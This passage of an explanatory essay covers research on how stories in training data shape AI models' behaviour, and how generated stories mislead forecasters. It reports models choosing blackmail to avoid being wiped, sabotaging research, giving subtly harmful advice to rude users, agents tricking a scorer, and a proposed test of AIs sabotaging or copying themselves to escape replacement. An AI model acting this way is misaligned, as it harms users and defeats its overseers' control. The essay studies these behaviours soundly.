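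The team also wrote about 12,000 stories in which the character shows good "mental health", for example by setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. A narrator describes the character's thoughts and feelings as well as its actions. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The improvement from training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter, but think any stories about kind, ethical AI might be enough.

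### A tested remedy and a less tested cause

These experiments are good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but much weaker evidence that stories caused the blackmail, because Anthropic did not run the same test on a model trained without science fiction.

Its most direct evidence about the cause comes from a test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the character of Claude, and that a different character brought out behaviour the model had learned earlier. The test doesn't show whether that behaviour came from novels, safety research or stories about ruthless people.

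Removing AI text, as Tice and colleagues did, is a better test of the cause. The fall from 45% to 31% suggests that such text does some harm, but it isn't enough to tell how much of the harm comes from fiction. Adding good examples to the model with most AI text removed lowered its rate from 31% to 4%. Because the examples helped even with most of the suspected cause gone, a remedy's success is weak evidence of what caused the problem.

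Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. That result can't be attributed to stories alone. Haiku 4.5 also trained on situations much like the test, and its developers warn that such training can hide a problem without solving it. Later models may have learned about the test from published discussions of it. The experiments with the stories avoid this last problem because they used models whose pre-training ended before Anthropic published the test.

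### Five thousand novels with a loyal AI

A project called Hyperstition, a word for a fiction that makes itself real, tried to supply better stories in bulk. It began with 5,000 AI-generated novels that retell existing plots with a helpful AI added, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion for Huck. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Aaron Silverbook explains that he borrowed the plots because models are bad at stopping at the right point and lose track of storylines. He also had the models work three random conventions from the website TVTropes into each novel.

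The second collection has 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each, in settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. The stories follow angelic beings who always help humanity, and each illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution. A developer can tell a model trained on these stories that it is one of the beings, which might let it avoid whatever it has learned about AI. *Special Persona Training*, the project's second progress report, notes that it was hard to get models to write about preventing human extinction, because the obvious antagonist was a "Doctor Apocalypse".

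Tice and colleagues tested both kinds of story on their small models, using 5,219 of the retold plots and 28,872 stories about the angelic beings. Both did much worse than the short documents about high-stakes decisions, even though the retold plots contained about 880 million tokens and the documents only 500 million. The stories about angelic beings produced better behaviour than ordinary training text when the prompt described the model as such a being. But the models in this comparison had also been trained on text with most discussion of AI removed, which lowers misalignment by itself, so the stories may explain only part of the improvement.

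Tice and colleagues call the results for stories negative, while *Special Persona Training* calls them "mildly positive". Tice and colleagues point out that most of a novel is scenery, plot and other characters, whereas their own documents are entirely about what an AI does and why. Those documents also resemble the test questions much more closely than novels do. A small model may be unable to generalize from a story about a kind companion on a raft to a decision about designing its successor. Hyperstition is now more pessimistic about fiction, and its report suggests using something as simple and repetitive as a cartoon for toddlers.

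Anthropic had better results with stories, perhaps because its models were larger or because its stories explain the characters' reasons. No known study has tried both collections on the same model, so these explanations are guesses.

### Learning from human characters

The loop depends on an AI assistant learning mainly from fictional AIs. *Story Imprinting* (2026) casts doubt on this, because its training stories contain only people. In one experiment, the researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one character asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking becomes insulting, and the helper responds with advice that sounds friendly but is subtly harmful.

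The trained assistant then did the same to users, in conversations unrelated to the stories. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and never with a polite one. After training on 6,000 harmless stories, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. The assistant had therefore learned a form of revenge, the motive of many fictional machines, from fewer than 2% of the stories, and those stories contained no machines.

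Even a character's body language can affect which tasks a model chooses after training. Kimi-K2.6, another model, chose a spreadsheet task over comforting somebody 43% of the time after training on neutral stories. This rose to 66% when the helper in the stories seemed to enjoy spreadsheets, and fell to 16% when the helper's fingers hesitated over the keyboard, although the helper never complained and still gave good advice.

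Assistants learned most from characters who resembled them. In one set of stories, a helpful character talked about bees when told not to do something, while a dismissive character talked about crows. After training, the assistant showed the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When researchers instructed the assistant to be dismissive, it talked about crows more often than bees.

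If this also holds for fictional machines, a calm and courteous one like HAL may be a worse influence than a robot that rages at its owners. The researchers tested stories about AI characters only in preliminary experiments, and habits did not transfer significantly more from these characters than from human ones. If that result holds, a blocklist of famous robots would miss much of the relevant fiction, such as a novel about a charming human adviser who ruins a rude client.

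These stories were artificial, and the models trained on them in concentrated form, whereas real training text mixes stories with a great deal of other material. The effect persisted after such mixing in some of the experiments but became substantially weaker in others.

### Goals from the task and from training

Fiction may also matter less than the goal in the prompt. When models chose blackmail, they often wrote that being wiped would end their ability to serve American interests. This is the usual argument that machines would try to preserve themselves, and a model could work it out from the emails without learning it from fiction such as *The Terminator*.

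Training also affects what a model will do for a goal, so the goal can't be the whole explanation. After training on the advice conversations, a model in the same situation considered blackmail, rejected it and accepted the shutdown, although its goal had not changed. A model might have learned ruthlessness from fictional AIs, from human characters or from rewards for finishing tasks by any means.

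An experiment could separate these influences by training two models, one with fiction about AI and one without, and testing each with and without an assigned goal. No known study has done this, but if removing the goal lowered the blackmail rate from 60% to 10%, while removing the fiction lowered it only to 50%, the goal would matter more.

There is more evidence that training can improve behaviour without stories. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, substantially reduced agents' misbehaviour by training them on documents that discuss the rules a model should follow. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded helpful traits in realistic situations and found improvements on dozens of tests, including some on subjects the training didn't cover. In OpenAI's earlier experiment, further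 reinforcement learning affected behaviour in realistic situations more than either set of documents did.

Rewards can also teach bad behaviour that stories about well-behaved AI would not prevent. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to trick a scorer, so training them on novels about honest robots might have made little difference.

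### Effects on the stories a model writes

No known study has trained a model on stories about AI and then measured how its own stories about AI changed, though several come close. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) follows the fiction of one family of models through four stages of training, from the base model to the finished assistant, but does not vary how much the models learn about AI. The *Story Imprinting* experiments trained assistants to write stories on request, then tested them in ordinary conversation. The models occasionally answered with narrative prose, and the researchers excluded those answers.

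A model that behaves better won't necessarily write gentler plots, since it can recognise a bad decision, as in SciFi-Benchmark, and still write about one. Many of Tice and colleagues' examples of good behaviour describe an AI that considers doing wrong before deciding against it. A model trained on them might write more scenes of temptation, and some could end badly.

The text that shapes a model's behaviour may also differ from the text that shapes its fiction. Hamilton and Mimno traced the lighthouses and characters called Elias in models' stories to small collections of post-training data, not to the books in pre-training. A few thousand preferred answers might therefore influence a model's robot stories more than the science fiction in its pre-training data does.

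Tice and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could fairly easily gather the missing evidence on whether text about AI affects the plots models write as well as the choices they make. They could ask each of the four main versions for 400 stories with the same open prompt and count the awakenings, uprisings, villains and rescues. If the version trained on bad examples wrote uprisings in 20% of its stories and the ordinary version in 5%, that would be strong evidence of an effect on plots. Models this small may write clumsy stories, but that would affect all four versions about equally.

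Anthropic, OpenAI, and Tice and colleagues have all deliberately trained models on text that other models wrote, which is the last step of the loop. This could also happen by accident, as generated stories spread online and developers collect them for training. If assistants mostly write about AI as they did for Beguš, with couples who live happily and a moral about love, later models would learn from gentler stories than the ones people wrote, and need not become more hostile.

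## Using generated stories as forecasts

Generated stories can mislead people as well as later models. A government planner can ask a language model for a scenario in which AI disrupts the food supply and have two convincing pages within a minute. If the model has reused a stock plot, the planner may prepare for the events in that plot instead of more likely disruptions.

### Why detail feels likely

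The supermarket story in which every chain's AI agent picks the same supplier depends on five events. Suppose each has a 70% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have happened:

| Event | Chance that the story is still on track |
|---|---|
| Most chains let agents choose their suppliers | 70% |
| Small mills close | 49% |
| The chains let their human buyers go | 34% |
| A harvest fails | 24% |
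| All the agents turn to one supplier, which can't cope | 17% |

Each event is more likely than not, but the whole story has about a one-in-six chance of happening. The rescue version requires even more details to turn out a particular way, including an agent that wants to defeat a law and a command that only one woman remembers, though many readers would still find it easier to picture.

The **conjunction fallacy** is rating a detailed claim as more probable than a plainer claim it contains. In one experiment, a group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though the first claim covers a suspension for any reason. In *Burdensome Details* (2007), Eliezer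 Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advises people to feel every added detail as a burden.

The conjunction fallacy is most common when an unlikely event is paired with a likely one that would help explain it. Good plots work in roughly this way. Science-fiction conventions probably add to the effect, because a reader who has seen many stories in which machines become conscious and rebel may accept the rebellion without asking what caused it.

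Multiplying the probabilities can also make a forecast too low. If the first three events in the table would make the last two almost certain, say 95% each, the total is 31%, not 17%. The total covers only this sequence of events. A cyberattack or a port strike could also empty the shelves, so a food shortage is more likely than this particular sequence.

The same arithmetic applies to serious arguments. *Forecasting and prediction* gives the probabilities that the forecaster Eli Lifland assigned to six premises much like Carlsmith's, but with a deadline of 2100 instead of 2070. His probabilities of 80%, 85%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95% multiply to about 35%, compared with Carlsmith's original 5%. Two people can therefore agree that every step is plausible and still assign very different probabilities to the conclusion.

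### Fictional evidence and fictional insight

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky writes that when he brought up advanced AI, the first reply mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. He argues that such examples are not evidence at all, because somebody made them up to entertain an audience.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why stories make poor forecasts. Writers leave out dull outcomes, and he quotes Bostrom's remark that no film shows humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, however probable that may be. A writer also can't answer "I don't know". Yudkowsky parodies a story that tries to, in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. A real story has to choose one weapon, and the reader gets thousands of similar choices together as one story.

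He is most concerned about where a discussion starts. If there were 1,024 equally plausible accounts of the future, evidence that halved the number eight times would leave four, and two more halvings would leave one. Most of the evidence is therefore needed just to get down to four. Somebody who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has picked one account out of 1,024 without that evidence.

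Yudkowsky thinks viewers treat a film like history from a similar planet, though few believe it is a prophecy. He caught himself doing this with a Vernor Vinge novel. When someone cited a weak character in it as a sign that linking brains to computers would not add much intelligence, he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character didn't exist.

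He complains that *The Matrix* makes people think of robot armies and a long struggle, when a superintelligence might win at once with nanotechnology. His argument also applies to the nanotechnology scenario, which is just as specific and needs its own evidence.

Wei Dai (2010), in *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight*, argued on the forum LessWrong that fiction can provide insight even if it provides little evidence. He mainly means that a story can show people a possibility they had never considered but should give more than a negligible probability. A perfect reasoner would have considered it already, but people have limited time and imagination. One commenter objected that serious analysis of what could happen should reveal such possibilities better than storytelling. Another answered that most readers would never have encountered some ideas about the future if they had waited for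 serious studies.

*Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* similarly distinguishes deciding which possibilities matter from estimating how likely they are. It cites *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, as a narrative that helps people understand what a forecast would mean. Even a reader who doubts every date in such a scenario could learn from it that automated AI research deserves attention.

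A generated story can suggest a possibility to investigate, but the model's choice of that possibility is weak evidence of how likely it is. Stock plots also offer little insight. Nearly everybody has already considered a robot uprising, so a planner would learn more from a dull draft about something less familiar, such as mills that negotiate by telephone.

### The same question, asked as a forecast and as a story

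Language models learn a lot about the real world, so their predictions can be useful. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested whether asking for a story makes those predictions better or worse. The test used 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the models' training data ended, such as elections, inflation figures and film awards. The models received summaries of recent news with each question.

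One of Lu's two prompts told the model that it was an expert forecaster and asked for a probability. The other asked for a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the outcome. Lu had to insist that Silver and Tetlock are never wrong, because otherwise the models sometimes wrote a scene in which the two forecasters sigh over a failed prediction.

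Lu measured accuracy with the **Brier score**, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

| Model | Direct forecast | Story script |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
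| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

Most models did worse with the script. o3, the most accurate model when asked directly, lost so much accuracy that it fell slightly behind GPT-4o, while Qwen3-235B did marginally better. The outcomes were known an average of 38 days after the forecasts, so the test can't show how well any prompt works for forecasting AI in 2040. All the models tested are now old.

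An earlier study, Pham and Cunningham's *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories* (2024), found the opposite. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about events of 2022, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 was significantly more accurate when it told a story set in the future whose characters looked back on the events. Perhaps a story improves the forecasts of a model that would otherwise refuse or hedge, but worsens those of a model that would give a probability if asked. Neither study tested this explanation, though Lu was interested in the story prompt partly because people use fiction to get around refusals.

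A model asked for a prediction may still write fiction. Its training text contains no real news reports from 2040, only novels and speculation set in that year. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) tentatively suggests that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction for this kind of reason, and calls for more study. A planner who asks for "a news report from 2040" could therefore easily get fiction in the form of a news report.

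### Forecasts have stock content too

A Delphi study questions a panel of experts over several anonymous rounds and uses each round's answers to shape the next. To explore the future of generative AI, *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) replaced the experts with 5 or 15 copies of GPT-4o mini, each with a randomly chosen nationality, education and field of work. The researchers ran the study 12 times, with five rounds each time.

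The simulated experts focused on policy. Geopolitical tension and international collaboration came up in all 12 runs, economic inequality in 11 and regulation in at least 10. The experts warned of "digital iron curtains" and proposed AI embassies, AI trade zones and a global AI treaty. They did not discuss existential risk or conscious machines.

These results don't show that asking for a forecast gets rid of science fiction. The researchers wrote the opening questions to be constructive and forward-looking, which they admit partly explains the positive tone. They also didn't ask the same model, GPT-4o mini, for stories for comparison. That model wrote Rettberg and Wigers's stories of reviving small towns, so its forecasts may be mild because nearly everything it writes is mild. All 12 runs also used this one model, so they are much closer to one opinion than to 12 independent ones.

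The absence of a topic from generated stories is also not evidence that its risks are small, since a model can leave out a subject because of its training or its developer's rules. In Lu's test, both DeepSeek models left nine questions about China and Taiwan unanswered because of censorship in the company's official service.

Changing a single word in the request can change the content of the response. For his University of Turku thesis, *ChatGPT, describe the future in 2050*, Lantta (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek to describe a "possible", "probable" or "preferable" future in 2050. He collected 36 texts for each word, 108 in all. Most were bulleted lists, although he hadn't asked for lists.

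Of the 36 preferable futures, 22 treated nature as sacred or people as deeply connected to it, compared with only 5 of the probable ones. This was the clearest difference. Asking for "probable" futures also produced the most dystopian scenarios.

Asking for "probable" futures did not make the texts more cautious about technology. Ideas such as superintelligent machines, space colonies and greatly extended lives appeared in 24 of the probable futures, 25 of the possible ones and 18 of the preferable ones. The difference between 24 and 18 could easily be chance, but if the word "probable" had made models stick to likely developments, these ideas should have appeared in far fewer of the probable futures than of the possible ones. Lantta concludes that it would be misguided to treat the probable futures as predictions.

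### A test of dramatic wording

The studies above changed the task or a single word, but not how dramatically the prompt described the situation. Another LessWrong post proposes an experiment that would vary both the task and the drama. A model would read about an AI system that learns its developers will replace it with a newer one that doesn't share its values. Half the descriptions would read like a thriller and half like an office memo. The model would then either write a science-fiction story about what happens next or predict what would realistically happen. The researchers would count how often the AI in the answer tries to sabotage its replacement, copy itself elsewhere or influence the people in charge.

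The post contains no results, and no known study has run the experiment. These invented figures show how to read it:

| Share of answers in which the AI misbehaves | Thriller wording | Memo wording |
|---|---|---|
| Write a story | 70% | 55% |
| Predict what would happen | 40% | 15% |

The difference between the rows would be unsurprising, because a model should predict more sabotage in stories than in real offices. The bottom row matters more to a forecaster. If the facts were identical, a jump from 15% to 40% would mean that dramatic style alone had shifted a serious forecast towards a rogue-AI plot.

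Keeping the facts identical across the four versions would be difficult, because a thriller might mention that an engineer looks frightened, which is a stylistic detail but also a reason to expect trouble. All four versions are also cued prompts, because they start with a conflict of values.

### Correcting a draft

The planner can improve on the first scenario in several ways, though researchers have tested only some of them.

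The best-supported change is to ask the model for a prediction instead of a story. The question needs a date and a checkable result, such as whether any of the ten largest supermarket chains will ration bread before the end of 2035. Lu found it slightly better to ask for a range of probabilities before a final number. These results come from questions about the next few weeks or months, so they are only a reasonable starting point for longer forecasts.

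Next, the planner can require a cause for each step. Models often leave causes out. Lantta found that they rarely explained how people's values would change by 2050, and the one clear explanation he mentions was contact with extraterrestrials. But each cause adds a detail, which can make a scenario more convincing and less probable. The planner can at least ask for a probability with each cause, given the earlier steps, and multiply these to estimate the probability of the whole scenario. No known study has tested whether this makes forecasts about AI more accurate.

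Supplying a threat model in the prompt is also untested. The planner could describe how companies come to depend on AI buying agents and how the agents could then cause a shortage, and ask the model to find the weakest step. The model will probably return much the same account in better prose, which wouldn't be independent support for it. It may help to supply two accounts, one in which a criminal hijacks the agents and one in which they all work as intended, and ask what somebody would notice first in each.

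Many drafts are better than one, but they are easy to misuse. Lu asked each model for five separate forecasts per question and combined them to reduce the effect of odd answers. This removes some random error, but it doesn't correct a general tendency to guess too high. Counting how often an event appears in stories is even less useful for estimating its probability. If 30 of 100 drafts contain an uprising, the planner has learned how often the model writes about uprisings, not how likely one is.

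Drafts are more useful as a source of overlooked possibilities, but only if they differ from one another. Lantta found that repeating the same prompt in new conversations produced texts that were too similar, so he asked for "another" future three times within each conversation. The later texts then depended on the earlier ones, which makes counts based on them less reliable, but they can still be used to find ideas.

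Finally, a person can read the draft and mark its conventions, using written rules like those for a content analysis. This too is untested as a way to improve forecasts. For the Meridian story, the marks might lead to these questions:

| In the draft | Convention | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The network becomes aware of itself at 3:14 | Sudden awakening | What can it do at 3:15 that it couldn't do before? |
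| Every robot attacks the people nearby | Robot uprising | Who gave one system control of all the robots? |
| It despises its owners | Humanlike villain | Would a badly chosen target lead to the same behaviour? |
| Dana Holt tears out the processor and the attack ends | Lone-hero rescue | Why is there no backup, and who unloads the ships the next day? |

When a sentence in a generated story follows a science-fiction convention, that is a reason to look for evidence of its claim rather than delete it. In June 2026, a reader who deleted every scene of machines acting together would have removed the closest thing to a warning about the attack on Hugging Face.
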